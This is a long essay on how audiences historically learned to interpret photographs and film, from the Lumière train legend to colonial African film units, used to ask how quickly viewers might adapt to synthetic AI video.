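# How audiences learned to read photographs and film, and what that predicts for synthetic video

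## What has to be learned when a visual medium is new

People have to learn something before they can watch a new visual medium the way its makers intend. Film historians, colonial officials and psychologists have written about that learning for more than a century. Their subjects include the first paying audiences for projected film in the 1890s, African villagers at government film shows from the late 1920s to the 1950s, babies with picture books, and a few adults in remote places who saw their first film in front of a researcher. Much of this writing claims that some "naive audience" cannot tell images from reality or cannot follow a film. Such claims, the best known being the story of early filmgoers fleeing from a train on the screen, need testing no matter who makes them.

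The subject matters again because of synthetic video, which is made wholly or partly by a generative AI model. (A deepfake is synthetic video that imitates a real person.) If audiences adjusted to photographs and then to film, how fast will they adjust to this? Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave one forecast in a slideshow he posted at the end of 2025, which is described in Slashdot's *You Can't Trust Your Eyes To Tell You What's Real Anymore*. He wrote that for most of his life he could assume that photographs and videos showed things that had happened. Now he can't, and he thinks "it's going to take us years to adapt" (quoted in TechSpot). He expects people to start from scepticism and to look at who is sharing a clip and why.

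"Adapt" is vaguer than "years", which could mean three or thirty. "Adapt" could mean starting from scepticism or checking who shared something, which are different habits. A person can doubt every clip and never check a source, and such doubt is a general leaning rather than a skill at separating real from fake. Neither habit has much to do with what a baby learns from a picture book.

The media in question arrived over almost two centuries:

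- 1839: Louis Daguerre's photographic process becomes public in France.
- 1895: The Lumière brothers project films to a paying audience in Paris.
- Late 1920s: William Sellers, a British health official, begins showing health films in Nigeria.
- 1939–1955: The Colonial Film Unit makes films for audiences in Britain's African colonies.
- 1990: Adobe's Photoshop brings digital retouching to desktop computers.
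- 2025: Google announces Veo 3, which generates video and sound together, and which ended the "silent era" of AI video according to TechRadar's *Google's Veo 3 marks the end of AI video's 'silent era'* (2025).

### Five abilities

"Learning to read" photographs or film lumps together five abilities.

1. Picture recognition is seeing what objects, people and spaces an image shows. Someone glances at a snapshot and sees her brother on a beach.
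2. Following editing conventions means understanding the regular ways in which film joins and moves views, such as cuts, close-ups, pans (the camera turning) and fades. A soap opera shows the front of a house, then a woman at a kitchen table, and the viewer takes the kitchen to be inside the house.
3. Knowing that an image is not the thing itself. Nobody puts a bucket under the television when it rains in a film.
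4. Telling staged film from a record of events, where staged film means events that people acted or re-enacted for the camera. A viewer knows that the detective in a crime series is an actor and that the detective at a televised press conference is not. Synthetic video stretches this ability, since nothing at all need have happened in front of a camera.
5. Deciding which sources to believe. A clip of a flooded street arrives from a stranger's account, and the person who receives it looks for it on the local broadcaster's site before passing it on. This depends on provenance, meaning information on who made a recording, when and how, and whether anyone altered it.

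Recognising what a picture shows seems to be the easiest skill to acquire. At the Lumières' first public show, 33 Parisians watched ten clips of scenes such as a couple feeding a baby. *Watching Movies for the First Time* (2013) notes that such films were easy to recognise even though they were new. But each clip was a single shot, so the audience did not have to work out how one shot related to the next.

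Connecting shots is a separate skill from recognizing what they show. In *Revisiting the Kuleshov Effect with First-Time Viewers*, Ildirar and Ewing (2018) studied 20 people aged 58 to 72 who lived in isolated houses in the mountains south of Isparta, Turkey. The term "first-time viewers" fits only people whose lack of experience has been established, not assumed from their origin or schooling. These viewers had heard of television, and all of them owned photographs. Each watched short clips in which a shot of a man's face was followed by a shot of a plate of soup, a gravestone or a little girl. They could name what they saw, though they often took the plate for a cooking pot, and they could tell a happy face from a sad one. But when the man's face was expressionless, none of them placed him together with the soup. To them, a man had come and gone, and then a plate had appeared, which some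 said "should be in the kitchen". Twenty experienced viewers from the same region put the man and the plate together every time.

So these people could recognize pictures but did not know the editing conventions, or at least not all of them. Birkbeck's *The art of film* recounts an earlier study in the same mountains, in which viewers saw a house from outside and then a woman indoors. When the researchers asked about the outside of the woman's house, a typical reply was "I have never met her before, how can I know her house?" The reply makes sense if the viewer doesn't know that the cut is meant to place the woman inside the house just shown. Viewers found some clips easier than others. *Watching Film for the First Time* found that they did better when a clip followed a familiar line of action, and *Audio Facilitates the Perception of Cinematic Continuity by First-time Viewers* found that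 a conversation or a barking dog on the soundtrack often helped people connect the shots.

Skill at following edited film can mislead a viewer. The crew of *Just a Gigolo* (1978) filmed David Bowie and Marlene Dietrich in separate rooms, months apart, for a scene in which they talk to each other. Practised filmgoers thought the two were together. Ildirar and Ewing point out that first-time viewers of similar sequences did not make this mistake, and saw two people in the same place at different times. That was hardly better judgement, because they had missed the point of the cut, but experience with film evidently doesn't improve every ability.

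Babies can also recognise a pictured object without knowing that it is only a picture. *Grasping the Nature of Pictures* reports that nine-month-olds in the United States and the Ivory Coast felt the objects in pictures and tried to pick them up off the page, even though infants can tell a real object from a depiction of it. By the middle of their second year, children point at pictures and name what is in them, according to *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information*.

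Children learn to judge what is real on television in stages, over several years. Chandler's *Children's Understanding of What is 'Real' on Television* reviews studies in which four-year-olds already knew that the things on the screen were images, but children mostly stopped treating television as a window on real life at around eight. By about ten, they judged what was factual roughly as well as adults. Yet in one study, only 65 per cent of 11- and 12-year-olds completely understood that actors play the characters. Robert Hawkins, who gave questionnaires to 153 children in the 1970s, had warned that judging what is "real" on television has several dimensions and that children may progress along them at different rates. Chandler cites evidence that judgements of what is factual depend mainly on a child's mental development, not on experience with television. Adults facing a new medium have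 already gone through that development, so these ages don't indicate how long adults will take to learn it.

### A fake newsreel in 1934

Adults who can follow any film may still mistake staged film for a record of real events. In 1934 the novelist Upton Sinclair, a socialist, won the Democratic primary for governor of California, and Hollywood's studio heads set out to stop him. Greg Mitchell, who wrote a book about the campaign, describes their effort in *How Hollywood producers created the first conservative political attack ads* (Los Angeles Times, 2022). Irving Thalberg, a producer at the studio MGM, was behind three shorts in the style of newsreels, the brief news films that cinemas ran with the main feature. Almost every cinema in the state showed them. In the first two, a cameraman interviews upstanding voters who support Sinclair's opponent and many shabby ones who support Sinclair.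 The third shows menacing tramps climbing out of a boxcar, coming to live off California under Sinclair.

Smithsonian magazine's *The Traumatic Birth of the Modern (and Vicious) Political Campaign* says that actors played the voters and spoke lines from a script. It also says the shots of the tramps were stock footage, but Mitchell writes that a crew travelled to a railway town to document the scene, "or invent" it.

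Few people in those audiences probably had trouble following a cut, since Californians had been going to the pictures for a generation. But they had no way to judge the source, because the shorts carried no credits and no MGM logo. Smithsonian magazine quotes Mitchell as saying that people "believed everything that was in the newsreels". That is too strong, since the same article reports that Sinclair's supporters booed, demanded refunds and rioted. It is unclear whether the people who booed had spotted the staging or just hated the politics, though for many it was probably the politics. Sinclair's loss, by more than 200,000 votes out of 2.3 million, can't show how many people believed the films either, because none of the state's 700 or so newspapers had endorsed him.

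Viewers have little left to learn about recognising what synthetic video shows or following its cuts, because the clips borrow the look and editing of ordinary film. They may still have to learn to tell generated footage from recorded footage, or to choose whom to believe. How quickly they do so probably depends on how often they discover their mistakes and whether they can trace a clip to its maker. The speed at which earlier audiences learned to follow a film is a poor guide to how quickly viewers will learn these skills.

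### Who ran colonial film, and why

Many claims about naive audiences come from British officials in Africa, who had their own reasons for showing films. William Sellers was a sanitary superintendent in Nigeria and a keen amateur filmmaker. He said he had toured the country with his film *Plague* in 1926, but Newell (2017) notes in *The Last Laugh* that most sources date its release to 1929. In 1931 he got equipment from the Colonial Development Fund, and by 1936 the medical service had a Health Propaganda Unit, which toured with films like *The Construction of Bored-Hole Latrines*. The promoters wanted to spread European ideas about hygiene and hoped to teach colonial subjects to take a modern part in the world economy.

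The Ministry of Information set up the Colonial Film Unit in 1939 to explain the war, mainly to African audiences, and from 1945 the unit turned to instructional films, according to Learning on Screen's *Colonial Film Unit*. It produced more than 200 films. Sellers, who led the unit, was still more an administrator than a filmmaker, and immigration records for 1936 list him as a "sanitation inspector", according to Rice (2015) in *‘Are you proud to be British?’*. Rice argues that the shows served the government as political events almost regardless of what was on the screen. In 1941 Sellers recommended a programme in which an interpreter warmed up the crowd by asking three times, the last time at full volume, whether they were proud to be British, but by 1951 he was suggesting "are you all well?" instead.

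The officials who described these audiences worked for the government that paid for the films and wanted the message to get through. Their unit also filmed in a simplified style based on its theory of what villagers could follow. In 1943 it ran its first audience survey and sent the questions to colonial administrators.

### A viewer's failure and an observer's report of failure

Evidence that viewers lacked an ability and evidence that an official thought so are different things, and in an archive they can look exactly alike. Norman Spurr, one of the unit's more careful observers, watched a rural audience in what is now Tanzania see the South African musical *Zonk* in 1950. Crowds at these shows normally talked all the way through. This one was almost silent, which "suggested at first glance", Spurr wrote, that people either were not following the film or did not like it. He then added: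 "Nothing was further from the truth." If he had stopped at the first glance, the file would now hold a tidy record of incomprehension. (His second reading is an official's too, and counts for less than an answer from someone in the crowd.)

Laughter troubled colonial officials more than silence did. One information officer in Kenya was upset that people laughed at wounded men in war films, and concluded that Kenyans had not reached the stage of being "capable of feelings for others". Peter Morton-Williams, who studied Nigerian audiences for the Colonial Office in 1952, found that audiences also laughed at *Amenu's Child*, in which a baby dies after its parents take it to a traditional healer. When he asked why, Yoruba viewers told him that the mother was a fool for refusing the hospital, that the sorrow looked false because the acting was poor, and that the jump from a living child to a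 dead one had startled them. Their complaint about the acting shows they knew the film was staged. Newell, who compares these reports, thinks the laughter may sometimes have expressed contempt for the government's message, a possibility officials overlooked when they called it cruelty.

Showing that a viewer lacks an ability takes more work. Ildirar and Ewing interviewed every participant about past experience of film and television, and asked each one to describe the view from a window to check their eyesight and understanding. They began with the same question after every clip and included a comparison group from similar villages. Even with these controls, failing with one clip did not mean that a viewer lacked the ability. After the first three participants made no connection between the shots, the researchers added a clip in which an old woman looks down and then a plate of soup appears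 on a low floor table, the kind these villagers ate from. Every first-time viewer said that the woman was sitting at the table.

Young children may respond to an image as if it were real without believing that it is. In *Do young children think of television images as pictures or real objects?* (Flavell et al., 1990), three-year-olds tended to agree that a bowl of popcorn on the screen would spill if someone turned the television upside down. The researchers thought the children had trouble keeping the ideas of the image and the real thing apart, and so had trouble knowing which one a question was about. They did not conclude that the children believed there was popcorn in the set. *To Grasp or Not to Grasp* (2012) re-examined babies' grasping at pictures by comparing realistic photographs with coloured outlines, abstract blobs and blank pages. Nine-month-olds grasped more at the photographs,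 but only 24 per cent grasped exclusively at photographs, and the most common response to every kind of picture was to rub or pat it.

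## Did early audiences mistake film for reality?

In the best-known story of people mistaking an image for reality, a Paris audience supposedly fled when the Lumière brothers showed a film of a train pulling into a station. Georges Sadoul, whose history of film became a standard work, wrote that spectators jumped up, afraid the engine would run them over. A German railway company's customer magazine reported that they ran out of the hall. In *Lumière's Arrival of the Train* (2004), the film historian Martin Loiperdinger collected many such versions and found that mainstream histories cited no source from the time.

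### No trace of a panic

The popular story of an audience panicking at the Lumières' film of an arriving train gets the date wrong. Their first programme for a paying audience, on 28 December 1895, did not include such a film. The earliest mention of one that Loiperdinger gives is from a Lyon newspaper of 26 January 1896. The company made several films of this kind, and Louis Lumière did not shoot the famous one, at La Ciotat on the south coast of France, until the summer of 1897. An audience could have panicked in 1896, but only at a different train film.

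On Loiperdinger's behalf, Anne Gautier checked the relevant Paris police files and found no record of a panic. He knew of no press report of one, and the Lumière brothers' published letters don't mention one.

Missing records are often weak evidence, but a panic in this room would very likely have left some. Ludwig Stollwerck, a Cologne chocolate manufacturer who wanted the German rights, visited in March 1896. He described a basement of about 12 metres by 8, with 180 seats, standing room for 30 or 40 more, and "some rather steep and unpleasant stairs". At one franc a ticket, the takings had reached 2,500 to 3,000 francs a day. Within a couple of weeks of the opening, the manager of the screenings had reportedly hired guards to control the crowd at the door. Loiperdinger assumes a hundred people at each show and a new show every half hour, so two hundred people had to squeeze through the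 entrance at each changeover. If a hundred of them had bolted for the stairs in the dark, some would have been hurt, and the police or the newspapers would very likely have heard about it.

This is a good argument that there was no stampede in the basement of the Grand Café. It is weaker evidence that nobody shrieked or started to rise from the front row, since people wouldn't have called the police about that. It has no bearing on what happened in Berlin or Nizhny Novgorod.

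Loiperdinger also doubts that the picture could have fooled anyone. Stollwerck gave its size as 2.8 metres by 2. The film was silent, black and white, and lasted less than a minute. The projector ran at 16 to 20 frames a second with a two-bladed shutter, which produced 32 to 40 flashes a second. Viewers would have seen flicker, which disappears only at about 48 flashes a second. The projector also rattled right behind the audience. Loiperdinger, who has shown films on an original Cinématographe, compares the effect to Super 8 home movies.

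That is probably weaker evidence than he suggests, because hardly anyone in 1896 had seen a better moving photograph on a screen, and a crude image can still startle. Stronger support for his case comes from people who complained about the flaws at the time, including one of the legend's supposed witnesses.

### From "as if" to a stampede

Félix Regnault wrote about the Cinématographe on 30 May 1896 in *L'Illustration*, then the leading magazine in Paris. He wrote that the locomotive looked small at first and then immense, "as if it were going to crush the audience". In the same sentence he says that one has an impression of depth even though a single image is unfolding before one's eyes, so he was explaining how a flat picture could look solid. He doesn't report anything the audience did. He then complains at some length about glaring spots, jitter, scenes that break off, and a show that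 ends at its most beautiful moment. If he had feared for his life, he would presumably have said so before listing these faults.

Ottomar Volkmer, the president of Vienna's photographic society, used almost the same figure of speech in 1897: "it seems as if it were going to run into the spectators". Loiperdinger observes that removing the "as if" from either sentence produces the legend.

Maxim Gorky's account of an oncoming train looks like better evidence of terror when people leave out his next line, as they tend to. Gorky, then a young journalist, saw a Lumière programme at the fair in Nizhny Novgorod in the summer of 1896. He wrote that the train sped right at you and seemed about to turn you into "a ripped sack full of lacerated flesh and splintered bones". The next line is "But this, too, is but a train of shadows." Christie (2018) omits it in *What Really Happened at the First Moving-Picture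 Shows*, although he considers the panic a myth. Zone's *Lumiere Illuminated* also omits it, although it reviews the article that prints the passage in full.

Showmen helped spread the story that early film audiences panicked. For one publicity stunt in New York, they stationed paramedics with a stretcher at the entrance for sensitive viewers. In Atlas Obscura's *Did a Silent Film About a Train Really Cause Audiences to Stampede?*, Loiperdinger says the anecdote was "already in the air before 1900".

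First-hand accounts of people screaming or running come later still. These are the reports that Loiperdinger and Christie quote, in the order in which people wrote them:

| Written | Who and where | Reaction described |
|---|---|---|
| March 1896 | A writer for *The Sketch*, London | Shifts uneasily, like most of the front row |
| May 1896 | Regnault, Paris | The engine grows "as if" to crush the audience |
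| July 1896 | Gorky, Nizhny Novgorod | Imagines carnage, then calls it a train of shadows |
| August 1896 | A journalist in Dresden | Regrets that the film ends just before a couple on the platform can kiss |
| 1897 | Volkmer, Vienna | The engine seems about to run into the spectators |
| 1913 | A Russian writer | Screamed, and so did everyone else |
| 1916 | Gustav Schönwald, on Berlin in 1896 | People fled from their seats |
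| Mid-20th century | Old men looking back | Panic, a rush for the exit, total darkness |

None of the listed accounts from 1896 or 1897 describes anyone leaving their seat. The first to mention screaming dates from 1913, when filmgoers had already been laughing for twelve years at comedies in which a yokel runs from a train on a screen. Its writer also remembered three or four hundred people spilling onto the platform in the film, which seems too many for a fifty-second film of a country station.

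Schönwald's account is the difficult one, because he worked as a projectionist in Berlin in the spring of 1896 and would have seen a great many audiences. He says that people "generally still played along then", which suggests they were enjoying themselves, but in the same sentence he says they fled because they thought the train would run right into the hall. Twenty years later, he may not have remembered whether they were playing along or afraid. The list is also short, and sceptics chose what went into it.

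### Flinching without believing

The train did make some people in the front rows uneasy, though. Less than a month after public screenings began in London, the writer for *The Sketch* reported that it rushed in so fast that he began to "think of railway accidents". Trains collided and derailed often in those years, and in October 1895 a locomotive had crashed through the wall of Montparnasse station in Paris, where a photographer took a picture of it hanging in midair. Christie thinks the panic story most likely grew out of this unease about trains and only later became a story about cinema.

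Stephen Bottomore collected early reports of fearful reactions, which he called the "train effect", in *The Panicking Audience?* (1999). He too seems to think mass flight was unlikely, according to a reader's summary of the article in an online discussion, *The Train's Coming At You!*. Another contributor to that discussion quotes the *Boston Herald*, without giving a reference, as describing an 1896 film of a New York elevated train as "so realistic as to give those in front seats a genuine start".

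Films of water reportedly startled audiences as much as films of trains did. In *A Cinema of Contemplation, A Cinema of Discernment*, Charles Musser describes the first night of Edison's Vitascope projector on Broadway in April 1896. The hit of the evening was a film of waves breaking against the pier at Dover, and Musser repeats the common report that people in the front seats flinched and started to get up. A reviewer wrote that "one could imagine the people running away", another account that describes the flight as imagined rather than observed.

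People can duck at an image without believing it is real, because the body often reacts to something growing quickly in front of the eyes before there is time to judge what it is. Film exaggerates this growth. The image of an engine doubles in width as the engine comes from 80 metres away to 40, and doubles again over the next 20, so it grows faster and faster even while the driver brakes. In ordinary sight the brain largely corrects for this, which psychologists call size constancy, but it corrects less when the image is on a flat screen. Loiperdinger argues that viewers who were new to film would have seen a train speed up when they expected it to slow down. That would have been unpleasant even for viewers who knew the train was not in the room.

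Even people with long experience of films still flinch at them. A contributor to *The Train's Coming At You!* remembers American high-school students watching *Ice Station Zebra* in a Cinerama theatre in the 1970s. When a plane flew straight at the camera, half the audience screamed and ducked. This is only one person's memory, but most readers will have a similar one, and nobody would conclude from it that the students thought a real plane was coming.

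What people did after a screening is a better guide to what they believed. According to Clément Maurice, who ran the first Paris screenings, audience members went to fetch their friends, which they would not have done if they had thought a real locomotive was coming at them. Maurice was recalling this almost thirty years later, so his account deserves as much suspicion as the stories of panic, but the takings Stollwerck recorded in 1896 support it.

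### Astonishment at a known illusion

The film scholar Tom Gunning denies the panic and argues that these audiences went to the shows to be astonished by what they knew was an illusion. Early films were often part of a magic show, for example at the Egyptian Hall in London. Their audiences were what Gunning calls "sophisticated urban pleasure-seekers" (quoted in *The Imaginary Perceived as Real*, 2019). Illusionists of the period made a point of presenting their tricks as tricks.

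Operators began a film by projecting a still photograph, which they held on the screen while they adjusted the framing. By the time they started to crank, everyone had taken a good look at a flat, motionless picture. When it began to move, the audience knew it was a photograph, and many reviewers singled out that moment as the thrilling one. Gunning compares the oncoming train to a roller coaster, where people enjoy the sensation of falling because they trust the machinery.

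These viewers had already seen pictures on a screen, and even pictures that moved. *Silent Films and Screaming Audiences* (Littau, 2005) lists shadow plays, magic-lantern shows and Edison's Kinetoscope, a coin-operated box that showed a film to one person at a time through a peephole. Few people in a big city can have come to the Cinématographe completely unprepared.

Gorky fits only half of this. He plainly knew what he was looking at, and he was first disturbed by how unlike life it was, grey and silent. But he didn't enjoy himself. He wrote that this mute life "begins to disturb and depress you". His articles are also weak evidence of how anyone reacted in the moment, because he describes carriages in another Lumière film in nearly the same words as the train. The carriages "move straight at you", as quoted by Slate, "into the darkness in which you sit". The repetition looks more like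 a writer's device than a record of two separate frights. Gusarova (2020), in *A train from hell and the culture of brothels*, adds that writers of the time habitually depicted the lower classes as "shadows". Gorky disliked the cliché, and she reads his "kingdom of shadows" as partly a comment on how the well-off look at the poor.

Early Russian filmgoers left records of gloom, delight and, much later, terror. Tsivian works from such records in *Early Cinema in Russia and Its Cultural Reception*. Loiperdinger counts him among the few authors who had already questioned the train legend, yet Christie takes the late memory of a rush for the exit from Tsivian's book. The music critic Stasov simply marvelled at "the sea moving just a few feet away from our chairs". Gunning seems right that most of these viewers knew they were watching a film, but his account of how they felt seems too neat.

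Musser raises a different objection to Gunning, who holds that early films came at viewers as a series of shocks and left no room for quiet looking. Musser replies that people had time to look around the picture, because the Vitascope ran its short films as loops and a catalogue recommended four or five minutes for each. He adds that an early poster shows the picture inside a gold frame, like a painting. Viewers also compared films. Edison filmed one railway's express to compete with a rival company's film of another, and a vaudeville regular could ask which train was faster and which picture flickered less. The two historians disagree about how people watched, but neither thinks audiences mistook the filmed train for a real one.

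Most of this evidence concerns city people who could spare a franc or a shilling, so it doesn't rule out that rural audiences mistook film for reality. One family anecdote suggests otherwise. The mother of Sadoul, the historian who wrote that Parisians leapt from their chairs, grew up in central France and first saw the sea in a film. When she finally visited the coast, she compared the sea with the rippling black-and-white picture she remembered, so she evidently had no trouble telling the two apart.

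### The countryman at the pictures

Filmmakers themselves portrayed the frightened viewer as a countryman. In 1901 the English film pioneer Robert Paul made *The Countryman and the Cinematograph*, of which less than a minute survives. Movies Silently's *The Countryman and the Cinematograph (1901) A Silent Film Review* describes a man in a smock, a garment that had been out of fashion for decades and marked him as a bumpkin. He gets up beside the screen and skips along with a filmed dancer. When a train comes at him, he runs. He returns to find a country couple courting, and the print breaks off there.

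Edwin Porter remade it for Edison in 1902 as *Uncle Josh at the Moving Picture Show*, which survives with its ending. Josh leaps from his box at a vaudeville theatre to court a dancer on the screen, then runs back when an express train appears. When he mistakes a girl on the screen for his daughter, he takes off his coat to beat her lover and tears down the screen. Behind it he finds a furious projectionist, and the two roll about on the stage, fighting. The dance and train films Josh watches were Edison's own, so the comedy also advertised them.

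Paul's film made a joke out of a story that was already going round, so it can't prove that audiences really panicked, though people have sometimes cited it as proof. Movies Silently interprets the film mostly as class prejudice and questions whether moving pictures stayed a mystery for long even in the remotest corners of England. Paying audiences had to spot Josh's mistake instantly to find the film funny, so by 1901 a filmmaker could count on an ordinary audience to know the difference between film and reality.

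Others read these films as lessons for rural or immigrant audiences in how not to behave. Thomas Elsaesser, in *Discipline through Diegesis*, asks whether any audience was ever simple enough to need the lesson. Such an audience could also hardly have learned from Josh that the people on a screen aren't there, because anyone who took film for reality would have taken him for a real man too. At most, they could have learned manners from him, such as staying off the stage.

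Elsaesser suggests, more subtly, that viewers laugh at the simpleton and feel superior to him, but that to feel superior they have to sit still and keep their own reactions to themselves. This is ingenious and may be true, but he argues from the films, not from reports of how audiences behaved before and after them. If exhibitors had complained in 1900 about people climbing on to the stage, and had stopped complaining by 1905, the idea would have some support. Without such evidence, the safest reading seems to be that the films were mocking the simpleton, and that Edison's was also doing a bit of advertising.

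### How long did any confusion last?

Nobody knows how many early viewers mistook film for reality. No one surveyed the audience at the Grand Café about whether the train was real, and none of the 1896 accounts describes a person who thought it was, though someone may have believed it for a second or two. Measuring how fast people got over the confusion would require knowing how many were confused at two different dates, so there is no learning curve that a forecast about synthetic video could extend. The lack of data also leaves no basis for the optimistic claim that audiences were fooled at first and then learned remarkably quickly.

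Musser infers from how the shows worked that the thrill faded, and he has good reason to, though no one timed it. A wave that breaks over the same pier again and again for several minutes must stop making people jump, and exhibitors raced to be the first to show films in each town. If he is right, audiences stopped flinching within minutes, or by a second or third visit. But they were getting used to a surprise, which has little to do with learning what to believe.

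One documented mistake about the La Ciotat film concerns whether the scene was staged, not whether the train was real. The bustle on the platform looks like chance, but Loiperdinger points out that only Lumière's two-year-old niece stares at the camera, although Lumière, a well-known local landowner, was standing there cranking a noisy machine. His mother, wife, sister-in-law and two nannies are also on the platform, and Loiperdinger concludes that Lumière had told everyone not to look. He can't tell whether the women who open the carriage doors at the end are searching for real guests or pretending to. Lumière mentioned his mother's part in a 1948 interview. Yet in 1960 the film theorist Siegfried Kracauer, who had spent much of his career thinking about film, still cited the station scene as an example of life at "its least controllable and most unconscious moments".

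## What the colonial film experiments did and recorded

Starting with a biologist in 1929, a handful of people in Britain's African colonies asked film audiences what they had understood, or at least watched and listened to them. Nobody had asked the audience at the Grand Café. The colonial findings conflict, and the Colonial Film Unit based its style on some of the weakest.

### Huxley's three films

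Julian Huxley toured Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) mainly to advise on how African schools should teach biology. According to Hansard (1931), the record of debates in the British Parliament, he took no pay for the tour, but the Empire Marketing Fund gave him 15 guineas for a report on using films where ordinary publicity had little appeal.

Huxley brought three films from the Empire Marketing Board, which promoted trade within the empire: *Cotton Growing in Nigeria*, *Fathoms Deep Beneath the Sea* and *The Life of a Plant*. Castro (2016), in a thesis on the colonial film units, says the three used different techniques and supposedly differed in difficulty. This was a sensible choice, because if viewers could follow one film but not another, Huxley would have a clue to what was causing the trouble.

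Huxley thought the viewers understood the films well, although between 80 and 90 per cent of them had never seen moving pictures. *The Kanye Cinema Experiment, 1944-1946* (Parsons, 2004) reports that Huxley tested schoolchildren and found no significant difference between their learning and that of children elsewhere. He did share some of the condescension of his time, and wrote that Africans took an almost childish pleasure in film.

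Pupils are a favourable sample, though, because they had practice in looking at what a teacher showed them and answering questions about it, which most villagers didn't. Viewers who couldn't yet connect one shot with another could probably still follow a film about how a plant grows. And "no significant difference" isn't a statistical result here, because Huxley had no matched class in Europe watching the same films. His tests are decent evidence that children new to film could see what it showed and learn from it, but poor evidence about whether they understood cuts and close-ups.

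### The Bantu Educational Kinema Experiment

The next attempt was far bigger. In 1932, John Merle Davis, who ran the research department of the International Missionary Council, led an inquiry into how copper mining was affecting African society in Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia). The inquiry convinced him that film was the best way to teach people who couldn't read. The Carnegie Corporation of New York gave him £11,000, according to The Spectator (1935), and three mining companies gave smaller sums. When the money ran short in 1936, the governments of Tanganyika, Kenya and Uganda together added £1,000 to keep the project going.

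Leslie Notcutt, a retired major who had made amateur films for the workers on his sisal plantations, directed the filming from a former German sanatorium in the hills of Tanganyika. Geoffrey Latham, who had been in charge of African education in Northern Rhodesia, took the films on tour and collected audiences' reactions.

In *The Bantu Educational Cinema Experiment* (1935), Merle Davis announced that the team would show trial programmes, study how people responded, and use what it learned to make the next ones. But Notcutt made the first seven films in forty days and another six while Latham was on the road. Between September 1935 and February 1936, Latham gave 95 shows to about 80,000 Africans, an average of about 840 per show. Then the touring money ran out. The team made the other 22 of its 35 films as the second tour ended or afterwards, and never toured with them. Notcutt and Latham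 thought most of these later films were better than the early ones, but they regretted having so few opinions about them and never learned whether their changes had made the films better.

Latham tried to have observers at every show who would report to him afterwards. They included officials, missionaries, anthropologists and educated Africans. Castro quotes Latham's explanation that the reports came partly from the observers' own impressions and partly from questions they asked viewers after the show. A reader of the results therefore can't always tell whether they reflect what viewers said or what observers guessed.

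What the observers mostly recorded was which films people liked. *Tanga Travel*, a travel film, went down well near the coast and aroused little interest inland. *Hides*, about cleaning and drying skins, pleased cattle-keeping peoples who had already heard something about the subject, and hardly anyone else. *Tax*, on why people should pay theirs, was popular in Tanganyika but drew enough criticism that Latham stopped showing it regularly. (A viewer can follow every shot of a film about tax and still criticise it.)

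According to *Films for African Natives* (1936), a report in New Zealand's Evening Star, Notcutt noticed that films made in one territory did not succeed when he showed them in another. He found rural audiences in Kenya "exceedingly practical in their interest" and keen on solid instruction, very different from the audiences in Tanganyika, where he had made the first films. *Films and the African* (Chirgwin, 1937), a summary of the project's report, adds that a film on soil erosion was particularly popular in Kenya, where erosion was a serious problem.

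The contrast between Kenya and Tanganyika may be the experiment's most useful finding. If Notcutt had worked only in Kenya and watched his Tanganyikan films fall flat, he could easily have decided that villagers were unable to follow films. Because he had seen the same films succeed a few hundred miles away, he looked for the reason in what people cared about. Some audiences missed the point of a carefully planned ending, while others appreciated it, especially when it concerned something familiar from daily life. The Evening Star's explanation is that African storytellers ramble and leave parts of their stories unresolved. That could be right, but nobody seems to have asked the audiences.

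Two of the most popular items suggest that villagers could follow quite a lot. In the film about the Post Office Savings Bank, two men receive their wages. One puts his money in the bank and the other buries it in the floor of his hut. A thief sees him do it and steals the money, and a chase through the forest follows. To enjoy the chase, a viewer has to recognise the thief from one scene to the next and remember what he did. The other item was a compilation of London scenes shot by several cameramen, ending with soldiers on parade and a march on the gramophone. Few people in the audience can have seen anything like it, but they may not have needed to follow much to enjoy the parade and the march.

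The team recorded commentaries for the films on disc in nine languages, and where none of the nine would do, a staff member or hired interpreter talked over the film. Notcutt and Latham believed that the commentary could save a bad film or largely spoil a good one. If they were right, the reactions they collected were partly reactions to the commentary, which may have been quite different in Kenya and Tanganyika.

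The team estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of the audience in the remotest villages had never seen a film. Chirgwin writes that Africans in Nairobi or Zanzibar, who knew Chaplin and gangster films, soon tired of educational ones, whereas villagers always liked them. He concluded that villagers should get educational films first, before they acquired a taste for thrillers. His comparison is about boredom, so it doesn't show that the townspeople had become better at following films, though they probably had.

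The experiment can't have proved Chirgwin's other conclusion, that film could bring about definite improvements in sanitation, farming and thrift. The van gave its 95 shows in about seventy localities and sixteen missions, so most places had only one show, and nobody went back to check for improvements.

### Sellers's rules and what they rested on

William Sellers was already showing health films in Nigeria when Notcutt arrived in Tanganyika, and his conclusions had more influence. *Films for Primitive Peoples*, published in Documentary News Letter in 1940, set out his five rules for such films. By then he was running the Colonial Film Unit, whose bulletin, Colonial Cinema, published its own version of the rules in *Films for African Audiences* (1943).

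| Subject | 1940 rule | 1943 version | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Slow, with scenes two or three times as long as English school audiences need | Scenes longer than educated audiences need | Illiterate viewers can't keep up with sudden changes |
| Composition | Very simple, with close and medium shots preferred to long ones | Needle-sharp images, and one main idea in each film | Viewers look at everything on the screen with equal interest |
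| Customs | Strict accuracy | No separate rule | Mistakes turn a serious film into a comedy |
| Camera and editing | No tricks, and three shots where one would normally do if continuity needs them | No pans, no dolly shots (the camera rolling on wheels), no views from high above or far below, but fades are safe | Tricks confuse illiterate viewers |
| Sound | Silent film with a commentary at each show | No separate rule | Local dialects vary too much |

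The sound rule is a practical way to show one film to speakers of many languages, and it involves no claim about how anyone thinks.

Of the other rules, the one about customs was probably the best supported by observation, since officials in several colonies reported that audiences laughed at details the film-makers had got wrong. But it fits poorly with the rest, which assume a helpless viewer. To laugh because an actor is wearing the wrong clothes for a wedding, a viewer has to recognise the people, understand the occasion and notice the mistake.

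The composition rule is linked to a story Sellers told in 1941 about viewers who noticed a chicken in a corner of the screen. At best, the story shows what the viewers mentioned, not what they saw.

The rule of "two or three times as long" was printed without a trial to support the figure. Such a trial would have meant showing the same scene at several lengths to similar groups and finding out when people stopped missing things. The reason given in 1943 was simply that illiterate minds were "not sufficiently versatile" for swift changes.

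There is at least an incident to support the ban on camera tricks. George Pearson, the Unit's senior director, described it in *Health Education by Film in Africa*. An audience watching a film about malaria saw a mosquito enlarged to fill the screen, and people said they had no need to worry because the mosquitoes in their country were small. Pearson gives no date, place or film title. Parsons advises treating stories of this kind skeptically, and somebody may have been joking. Even if the story is true, it concerns magnification and has no bearing on pans or camera angles. Sellers also did not object to close shots as such, since he had recommended them in 1940.

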